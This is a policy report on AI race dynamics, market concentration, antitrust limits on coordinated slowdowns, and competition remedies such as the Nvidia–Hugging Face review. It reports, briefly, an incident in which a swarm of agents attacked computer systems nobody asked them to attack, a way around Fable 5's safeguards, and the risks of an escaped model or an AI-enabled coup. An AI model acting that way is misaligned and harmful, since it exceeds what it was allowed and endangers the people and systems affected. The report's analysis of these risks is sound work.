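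Customers could also reward safety. Suppose their preference for safer products offsets half the competitive loss from precautions, so that a team's score is its capability minus s/2. The earlier calculation then doubles the safety level. Two bitter rivals with μ at 1 choose complete safety, and five choose 0.4 instead of 0.2. But this works only for dangers that customers notice and care about. An employer will soon stop using an agent that deletes company files, but may never learn that the same model would help someone build a weapon.

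Two models from 2026 support the original result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among competing firms and finds that a larger share of the pool goes into speed when there are more firms. Firms may race even when they expect the result to be bad for them, since a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway.

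*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates the risk of catastrophe in an illustrative scenario as 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. If the three developers could agree on the pace that suited them best, the risk would be 6%. They would also slow to that pace without an agreement if each immediately published everything it learned about improving its models, because none could then get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

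Gan's percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the rivalry so that three developers would race that fast. At the agreed pace, developers would nearly stop, devoting only 0.06% of their compute to making models more capable. This pace is optimal in the model partly because the model leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

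### Why the prospect of entrenchment makes a race worse

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a product immediately or test it first. The reward for being first strongly affects the outcome, as a simplified version of the model shows. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both products are safe and a 20% chance that both have the same flaw. Testing would reveal whether the products are safe. Releasing without testing costs a firm $2 billion on average, because expected damages exceed early profits. The later market is worth $10 billion if the products are safe.

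If both firms wait, they split that market and each expects $4 billion. If releasing first secures 80% of the market, a firm that releases alone expects $6.4 billion minus the $2 billion cost, or $4.4 billion. Its rival expects $1.6 billion from waiting and $2 billion from releasing too. Both therefore release untested products, and each expects only $2 billion. If releasing first secured just 70% of the market, a firm that released alone would expect $3.6 billion, so both would wait.

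Data feedback loops, switching costs and AI-assisted research can all increase the reward for being first, which pressures developers to skip tests well before any of them has won. A concentrated market might be calmer, but developers would have to get through an especially dangerous race to reach it.

Similar technology makes this race worse. An early release takes customers from a rival only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe. If the two products' flaws were unrelated, both would be safe 64% of the time instead of 80%. The average gain from releasing first would fall from $2.4 billion to $1.92 billion, which is less than the cost, so both firms would wait. But Choi and colleagues also find that when testing reveals little, each firm may wait too long in the hope that the other will release first and discover the flaws.

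### What fewer developers could do better

A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months on extra tests and still release first, which a developer with a one-week lead can't do. If concentration comes with a large lead, it can therefore give the leader time to be careful, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues when everyone can see the leader's advantage.

Fewer developers also give thieves fewer places to attack. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of losing its best model to theft in a year, the chance that at least one will is 41%. A single developer with the same defenses would face a 10% chance, and could afford better defenses by spending all the money in one place. It would be a more valuable target, but concentration would still reduce the risk of theft unless attacks became more than four times as likely to succeed.

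With fewer developers, inspectors could watch each one more closely but would have fewer others to compare it with. For example, if four developers meet a standard that a fifth calls impossible, inspectors know not to believe the fifth.

### What several developers could do better

Suppose five companies each supply AI to a fifth of a country's hospitals, and each has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year. There is a 23% chance that at least one supplier fails, but hospitals using the other suppliers can usually take the patients. With a single supplier, the chance of a failure would be only 5%, but a failure would affect every hospital at once. Choi and colleagues warn of such simultaneous disruptions. Having five suppliers would help much less if they had trained their models on one another's outputs and so shared the same faults.

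This comparison reverses for a disaster that nobody can contain. If a single escaped model could cause a global catastrophe, a 5% risk from one developer would be better than a combined 23% risk from five. People who worry most about loss of control therefore have more reason to favor concentration than people who worry about outages or abuse.

Rivals also find each other's mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, discovered the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Few outsiders have the expertise or computing power for this work, and fewer would if one developer employed most of the field. Staff would also have fewer alternatives to their employer. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI and build models their own way because investors were willing to fund a second company.

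A sole developer would also have more power that it could abuse, even to stage an AI-enabled coup, and there would be no competitor with a similar model to help stop it.

### Should the West have only one AGI project?

Some proposals would merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively rejects this idea.

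A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks that regulation could also restrain separate companies and that competition has some safety benefits, such as giving developers a reason to publish safety research and scrutinize each other's systems.

The effect on the race with China could be good or bad. If the United States combined its computing power in one project, it might gain a larger lead and therefore more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying harder to steal American models. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder even with a large lead.

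Forethought opposes a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival and would work more closely with the president. The public might also get less access to advanced AI, because nobody would be competing to sell it. To reduce these risks, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could limit the project's right to lobby or buy media companies. But officials could later reverse those rules, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

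This conclusion depends on how one ranks the dangers. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and accept that a higher estimate could change the answer. They are more confident that a well-designed version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly designed one. In January 2026 the group published *The International AGI Project Series*, which considers joint development by several governments. Such a project could end the race with China only if China joined it.

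### How developers have behaved

Some public evidence supports the idea that competition shortens testing. OpenAI waited about seven months to release GPT-4, when no rival had released a comparable model. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

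Competitors also affect when developers release models. Korinek and Vipra counted seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months and found that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place in a public ranking. OpenAI may have had finished versions in reserve, so the timing alone doesn't show that it tested those updates less.

At least one developer has used a lead for caution. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once publicly available models had narrowed the gap. This is the company's own account, but it fits the theory well, including the prediction that developers become less cautious as they lose their lead.

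An experiment offers weaker evidence about how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Each unsafe move also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated.

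### What banking suggests

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that it had in the United States. A bank that expects large future profits has a lot to lose by failing. If a gamble has an even chance of earning $4 million or closing the bank, a bank with $10 million of future profits would gain $2 million on average but lose an average of $5 million in future profits, so it refuses. If competition cuts those future profits to $2 million, the average loss is only $1 million and the bank accepts. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

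John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that borrowers take risks too. Suppose a business can turn a $100 loan into $110 for certain, or gamble on an even chance of $115 or nothing. If it owes the bank $104, the safe choice earns $6 and the gamble averages $5.50. If the bank has little competition and charges $108, the safe choice earns $2 and the gamble averages $3.50. High interest rates can therefore lead borrowers to gamble, and their defaults can cause the bank to fail.

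Keeley's argument applies best to an AI developer whose market position is already secure. A company with decades of profit ahead of it has good reason to avoid a scandal that could destroy it. Before the market settles, however, companies are still competing for those profits, and the more they expect to gain, the more reason they have to race. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a catastrophe would cost the world $20 trillion, a developer worth $2 trillion would lose at most a tenth of that, even if it had no competitors.

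Boyd and De Nicolò's argument has a loose parallel in AI. High prices might lead customers to save money by removing human checks or choosing a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, but this is speculative. Economists can study thousands of bank failures, but nobody has comparable records for frontier AI.

### Number, lead and accountability

Arguments about concentration often conflate how many developers there are, how far ahead the leader is, and whether outsiders can check and correct the developers.

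Reducing the number of developers may do little for safety unless it leaves only one. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, two bitter rivals still have a 50% chance of disaster. One strong competitor may be enough to make a developer hurry. A sole developer would escape that pressure but leave everyone else with no alternative to it.

A developer with a larger lead can be more cautious without losing its lead, but it may choose not to be. Anthropic used its early lead for safety research. Another leader might use that time to automate its research or sign up customers, which becomes more tempting the more that being ahead helps a developer get further ahead.

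Accountability has the best support in the cases described so far, though they are few and none was a catastrophe. Anthropic built a better filter for Fable 5 after the government blocked the model. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A legal deadline with fines might have shortened that delay, while having fewer rivals would not obviously have done so. Forethought's view that good design matters more than the number of projects is consistent with these cases.

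Accountability has limits as well. In Gan's scenario, making all three developers spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because they respond by racing faster. Outsiders would also need some influence over the pace of development, which the slowdown proposals of 2026 aim to give them.

A developer is also easier to hold to account if customers and governments can do without it, as the Pentagon could with Claude. A government that merged its developers to make them safer could not replace the resulting company, and would have to rely on inspectors and courts to control it.

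## Can the leading developers agree to slow down without shutting out rivals?

If rivalry makes developers skip precautions, as the race models predict, they could agree to slow down. Several of their leaders said in 2026 that they wanted to. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may also be protecting their profits, so antitrust law forbids many such agreements.

### The call to pace the frontier

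In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), points out that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that capabilities must improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. In a recent incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps:

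1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

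Elon Musk responded that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing development, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, also counts the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales a slowdown might reduce, had publicly opposed the idea two days before the essay. The supporters named no date or limit, so their replies committed them to little.

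On September 29, Amodei, Musk, Huang and leaders of Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: internal controls, a company team that tests them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and its checks do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

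### When does an agreement to slow down break US law?

The main American law on such agreements is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. A court first has to decide whether the companies agreed. A developer that slows down on its own does not violate the Act, and neither does a rival that sees this and independently decides to do the same.

Public statements can be evidence of an agreement. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development, which they claim could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an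 antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would slow down by itself, which is lawful, so the case could depend on whether the companies promised one another anything.

If the developers did agree, the next step is to decide what kind of agreement they made. Courts treat plain agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal per se, or automatically. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. If three developers agreed to release nothing for a year to keep their prices up, their executives could go to prison.

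Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by improving their products. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. Suppose three developers agree to release no model until outside testers confirm that it won't help anyone make a biological weapon. They have a good case for being judged by the rule of reason, because each can release its model as soon as it passes.

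Even then, safety is a weak defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, ruling that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Only Congress can make that exception. Developers could argue that shared tests give customers a product they can trust. But Amodei's main argument is that competition drives AI forward too fast, which is close to the defense the Court rejected.

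The White House's support doesn't exempt the companies' regular meetings under the accord from antitrust law either. In a 1940 case about gasoline prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' approval gives companies no immunity unless a statute authorizes it.

### What can developers tell each other?

Developers can share a lot of safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should cover information about ways to bypass a model's safeguards, accidents, and methods of testing for dangerous abilities. A developer can use such information to make its own model safer without learning what a rival plans to sell.

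Launch dates, prices and computing budgets are much riskier to share. But an agreement on pace depends on some of this information, because a developer that has paused will want to know whether its rivals are still training. Outside evaluators could help by inspecting each company's plans and telling the others only whether that company kept its promise. An evaluator that works at several companies would need strict rules against passing on anything else.

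### A floor or a ceiling under European law

A developer that sells in Europe must also obey EU law, even if it gets an exemption in Washington. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. It allows an exception if the agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

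In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The first agreement set a minimum standard that any company could exceed, while the second stopped the companies from competing to do better.

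An agreement on minimum safety tests for AI resembles the washing-machine case. A limit on the next model's capabilities is harder to defend because it directly restricts technical development. Developers would have to show that the limit was necessary and that customers would benefit from it.

### What an exemption would have to contain

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspects them of protecting their own position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But a company that wants to slow down and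 expects its rivals to race ahead could want both.

Any exemption would have to block private lawsuits, because even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, subscribers could still sue for three times their losses.

The Defense Production Act offers a model. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement the government has sponsored for national defense. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not serve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government extends it. Medical suppliers coordinated under such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. The law is mainly meant to increase supply, so a deliberate slowdown might need a new statute. That statute should list what developers may agree on, such as tests and waiting periods, and exclude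 prices, wages and customers.

Congress could also avoid the need for an exemption by imposing the slowdown itself. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, and they can lobby for it together without violating the Sherman Act. On November 30, Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the use of new models to build better ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that following the law should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic's leaked bill, by contrast, would have overridden some state laws.

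The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law can already recognize genuine, narrow safety cooperation. It probably can for shared tests and accident reports, but developers who agreed to a binding limit on progress would be taking a serious legal risk.

### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Developers could discuss everything they may lawfully share, but the talks could not hold a developer to a pause it wanted to abandon.

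Critics also worry that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the largest developers just as many others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports for NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to set the pace of a race his company is currently winning. Amodei's first essay gives critics some support, because it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

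A slowdown could be profitable even if nobody raised prices. Suppose two leaders each spend $10 billion a year on new models mainly to keep up with each other. If both stop, neither loses customers to the other and each saves $10 billion. They could spend the money on safety research, but also on signing up customers before smaller rivals catch up.

The reply is that only the leaders are close to building dangerous models, so a pause need not bind anyone else. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and must stop for four months when it reaches a danger threshold. A follower below the threshold can keep working, so the pause would weaken the leader's position by cutting its lead to two months.

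But the follower will reach the threshold too, and if it also has to stop for four months, the gap returns to six months. If the leader publishes the safety methods it developed during its pause, the follower may be able to pass the same tests immediately, which would keep the gap at two months. How much of its lead the leader keeps therefore depends partly on whether followers have to repeat its safety work.

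Followers that distill the leaders' released models could still fall behind during a pause, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. Following the rules could also take a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. An inspection program that costs $20 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at July's rate, but 10% of the revenue of a developer that earns $200 million.

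Chinese developers also complicate an agreement. If they did not join, they could catch up during a pause, which would limit both its length and any profits the leaders made from it. Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China while keeping American export controls. The controls might give American developers more time to be careful, but they would also hold back some of their strongest challengers.

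### What Anthropic did alone

Antitrust law did not stop Anthropic from slowing down on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

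*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause may be substantial commercially, but *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect, and the model does not measure whatever Anthropic gains from better security and alignment.

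Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Two analyses estimate how long these waits would delay major milestones if developers kept observing them as AI automated its own research. The second is Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

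| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait or longer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures in the third column are for waits of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock's is for 60. The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because each new AI model brings another wait. It stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

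Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop altogether.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public at $83 a share, and its price rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost. During a pause long enough to reduce the danger much, a rival that kept going could take the lead, so one company's restraint cannot replace a rule that binds all developers.

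### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

The simplest safeguard is for developers to publish what they have agreed and why, so that customers and smaller rivals can object before the agreement takes effect. Secret side agreements on prices or launch dates should lose any legal protection.

The trigger for a pause matters more. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, while Lifland prefers limits on the compute that developers use for AI research. Either could be fair to followers, depending on the details. Suppose a leader uses 1 million chips for research and a newcomer uses 100,000. Limiting every company to 500,000 would let the newcomer catch up, but freezing each company at its current level would preserve the leader's tenfold advantage, much as a cartel's production quotas preserve its members' market shares.

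Capability thresholds avoid that problem but are harder to measure. Lifland expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough to keep developing, because risk assessment is poor. Companies bound by a threshold should therefore not decide for themselves whether they have crossed it. Outside evaluators need access to internal models as well as finished products, or a developer could keep a dangerous model private and claim to have paused. Followers should also have a say in the tests, because the leaders could otherwise choose ones that only their own models were likely to pass.

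An end date keeps a temporary pause from turning into permanent protection. Five years, as in the Defense Production Act, is far too long when models stay at the frontier for only a few months. A six-month limit would force officials to reconsider the evidence regularly. They could renew the pause if the danger remained, but the companies would have to show what safety work they had done during it.

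## What can competition policy and public investment still change?

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but it would not stop a market lead from reinforcing itself. Governments have other tools for that, and each acts on a different part of that process.

| Remedy | What it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Leads that combine chips, cloud and models | Stops some useful combinations |
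| Limits on exclusive contracts | Foreclosure of suppliers and customers | Makes data centers harder to finance |
| Separation of cloud and models | A supplier's reason to favor its own models | Cuts off cloud companies' money for challengers |
| Data sharing | The data feedback loop | Rivals compete less for users |
| Portability of stored context | Switching costs | Exposes private information during transfers |
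| Equal access to the best models | The loop from AI-assisted research | Spreads dangerous abilities |
| Price regulation | Profits that pay for a monopolist's next lead | Slow rules and less reason to invent |
| Public compute | The loops from money and computing capacity | May enrich the dominant chipmaker |

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

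Open-weight models help followers catch up, and they can run on many companies' chips. Critics fear that Nvidia would steer users of these models toward its own chips and its proprietary software, CUDA. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate. In a letter quoted by Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*, they argue that Europe could escape dependence on a few companies' models but become dependent on one company's chips.

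Nvidia promises to keep the site open and not to favor its own hardware. It has a commercial reason to keep open models plentiful, since people who run them need chips. But it could favor its chips without removing anything from the site. If a new model runs well on Nvidia's chips on the day of its release but takes three more weeks to run well on AMD's, and the model stays competitive for four months, AMD misses about a sixth of that time. For the promise to be useful, Nvidia would have to guarantee rival chipmakers the same early access to models and software, and let an outsider check.

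The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and hurt rivals. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the questions accompany an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. None of this establishes wrongdoing, and Nvidia still expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

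### Why Europe may not be able to review the deal

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual sales in the EU. Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million worldwide. Nvidia is buying the company for about 86 times that amount, so the sales test doesn't measure most of what makes it valuable.

Article 22 of the EU's merger rules offers another route by letting national authorities refer smaller deals to the Commission. In a September 2024 case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, the EU's top court ruled that an authority cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. As a result, seven authorities withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI. Weil's *Catch me if you can* explains that the judgment left open what happens when an authority has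 "call-in" powers, which let it choose to review a deal below its usual thresholds. Eight EU countries had such powers in early 2025.

Italy used its call-in powers when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use AI chips efficiently, for $700 million. The Commission accepted Italy's referral and approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia sued anyway. It argues that Article 22 does not cover such discretionary call-ins and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). At a hearing in March, judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in Italy's courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026).

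The EU's General Court plans to rule on December 16, 2026. If it rejects both arguments, a country with call-in powers could refer the Hugging Face deal too. If Nvidia wins only on the deadline, those countries could still refer the deal if they act quickly. If Nvidia wins on its first argument, the Commission would need a referral from a country whose ordinary rules cover the deal. Germany or Austria might qualify because they can review some mergers based on price if the target does enough business there. Either side could appeal to the EU's top court.

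Some deals avoid merger rules. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license chip designs from Groq, a competitor, and hired its top executives. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (2026) sets out two senators' concern that the deal was a disguised takeover, and the Justice Department is reportedly examining the same question. A rule that treated a license plus the hiring of most key staff as a merger would cover such deals. It would have to exempt ordinary hiring, since staff who change employers help followers catch up.

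### Exclusive contracts and separation

Regulators can also limit contracts that keep rivals out. In the best-known chip case, Intel paid computer makers to cancel or delay products that used AMD's processors. The European Commission fined it €376 million for this in 2023, and a court reduced the fine in December 2025. The proceedings have taken more than 25 years, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*.

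A limit on contract length, like the one-year limit in the Google search judgment, is faster to apply because nobody has to prove harm in each case. One year would be too short for computing capacity, because builders borrow against long leases. A strict limit could reduce the supply of data centers and raise rents for small AI developers. A better rule might let AI developers resell capacity they have reserved. The builder would still get paid, and a newcomer could buy what a leader did not need.

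Separation goes further by forbidding a company to own both a cloud business and the models that compete for its chips. Congress tried something similar in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Railroads that owned coal mines had been able to put independent mines at a disadvantage. But in 1909 the Supreme Court let railroads keep hauling coal from companies in which they only held shares. This greatly weakened the rule until later decisions tightened it.

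The same loophole would matter in AI. A ban that covered only a cloud company's own models would affect Google DeepMind but not Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic. A ban that also covered investments would have denied Anthropic two of its largest early backers. Separation is hard to reverse and could weaken challengers, so it makes more sense once there is evidence that a cloud company has used its chips to hold back rivals. The FTC's documents show only that a cloud company could do this.

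### Data sharing can soften competition

A leader that has to share its data loses part of its advantage. But Hagiu and Wright (2021) point out in *Data-enabled learning* that rivals who expect to receive the data have less reason to win users of their own.

Suppose the data from each new customer will eventually be worth $12 to a newcomer. The newcomer can then sell at up to $12 below cost to win that customer. If a law will soon give it most of the leader's data, one more customer's data might add only $4, so it would discount by at most $4. The leader can then charge up to $8 more without losing anyone. Once the newcomer has the data, its product improves and competition becomes stronger. Whether users gain or lose overall depends on whether the benefits of that stronger competition outweigh the earlier higher prices.

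A regulator could reduce the early harm by ordering that a newcomer receive a one-time transfer of data collected before a fixed date. The newcomer would still need its own customers to get fresh data. The search judgment is the main current attempt at data sharing, but both sides have appealed, and its effect on AI developers is unknown.

Privacy rules, unlike data sharing, can entrench a leader. When users withhold data, a newcomer loses its way of catching up with a leader that has already learned what it needs. The cost of compliance can also push customers toward large suppliers. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the EU's privacy law taking effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Applying rules only to companies above a certain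 size avoids some of this problem.

### Letting customers take their context with them

Hagiu and Wright's work supports portability more strongly, because in their model data creates a network effect only if switching is hard. If people could take everything an assistant had learned about them to a competing one, they would have little reason to care which assistant others chose.

Until 1993, an American business that switched toll-free providers also had to change its number. The Federal Communications Commission then made the numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard found that, as the change approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free service, compared with those that did not, so even customers who stayed with AT&T benefited.

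An assistant's memory of a user is harder to transfer between companies than a phone number, and European data protection law has so far led to few direct transfers. A portability rule would need to specify a shared format and require companies to include what the assistant has inferred about the user, as well as what the user typed. It would also need to require strong identity checks, because otherwise a thief with a stolen password could download years of private conversations.

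### Equal access to the best models

A rule requiring developers to sell their best models to everyone on equal terms would weaken the self-reinforcing advantage they gain from AI-assisted research and stop them from favoring large partners.

Government action in 2026 mostly narrowed access to frontier models, as with the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. There is good reason to limit access to the most dangerous models. If each customer has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or misusing a model, the chance of at least one incident in a given year is about 2% with 20 customers and 86% with 2,000.

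But the developer does not have to choose those 20 customers itself. A regulator could publish security requirements and give every company that meets them access on the same day and at the same price. A small cybersecurity firm could then qualify alongside a large bank. Rival developers are a harder case because they could use their access for distillation. Limiting how many answers each customer can collect would help, but it would also restrict legitimate research.

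### The harm from high AI prices

Market power can hurt people who never buy AI. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argued in 2025 that it "leads to a double harm" (quoted in Bologa), lowering wages for displaced workers and raising AI prices.

This argument assumes that AI replaces workers, who then have to compete for other jobs, and that the seller of the AI can keep prices well above cost. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $10,000 to run. A monopolist could charge $45,000 and the employer would still replace the employee, but the employer would save only $5,000 and have little to pass on to customers. If competition lowered the price to $10,000, the employer would save $40,000. Customers might get much of that and spend it elsewhere, which would create some demand for the displaced worker's labor.

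High prices can also protect jobs. An employer would not replace a worker who costs $40,000 with AI that costs $45,000, but it would if the AI cost $10,000. Market power is therefore most harmful to workers where AI is so much cheaper than people that employers replace them even at a monopolist's price.

Some legal scholars want to regulate AI companies like utilities, with controls on price and quality. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that followers can match a leader's model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They add that some market power can be useful because the prospect of profit encourages invention. They deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and companies that own several layers of the AI supply chain, where the case for intervention is stronger.

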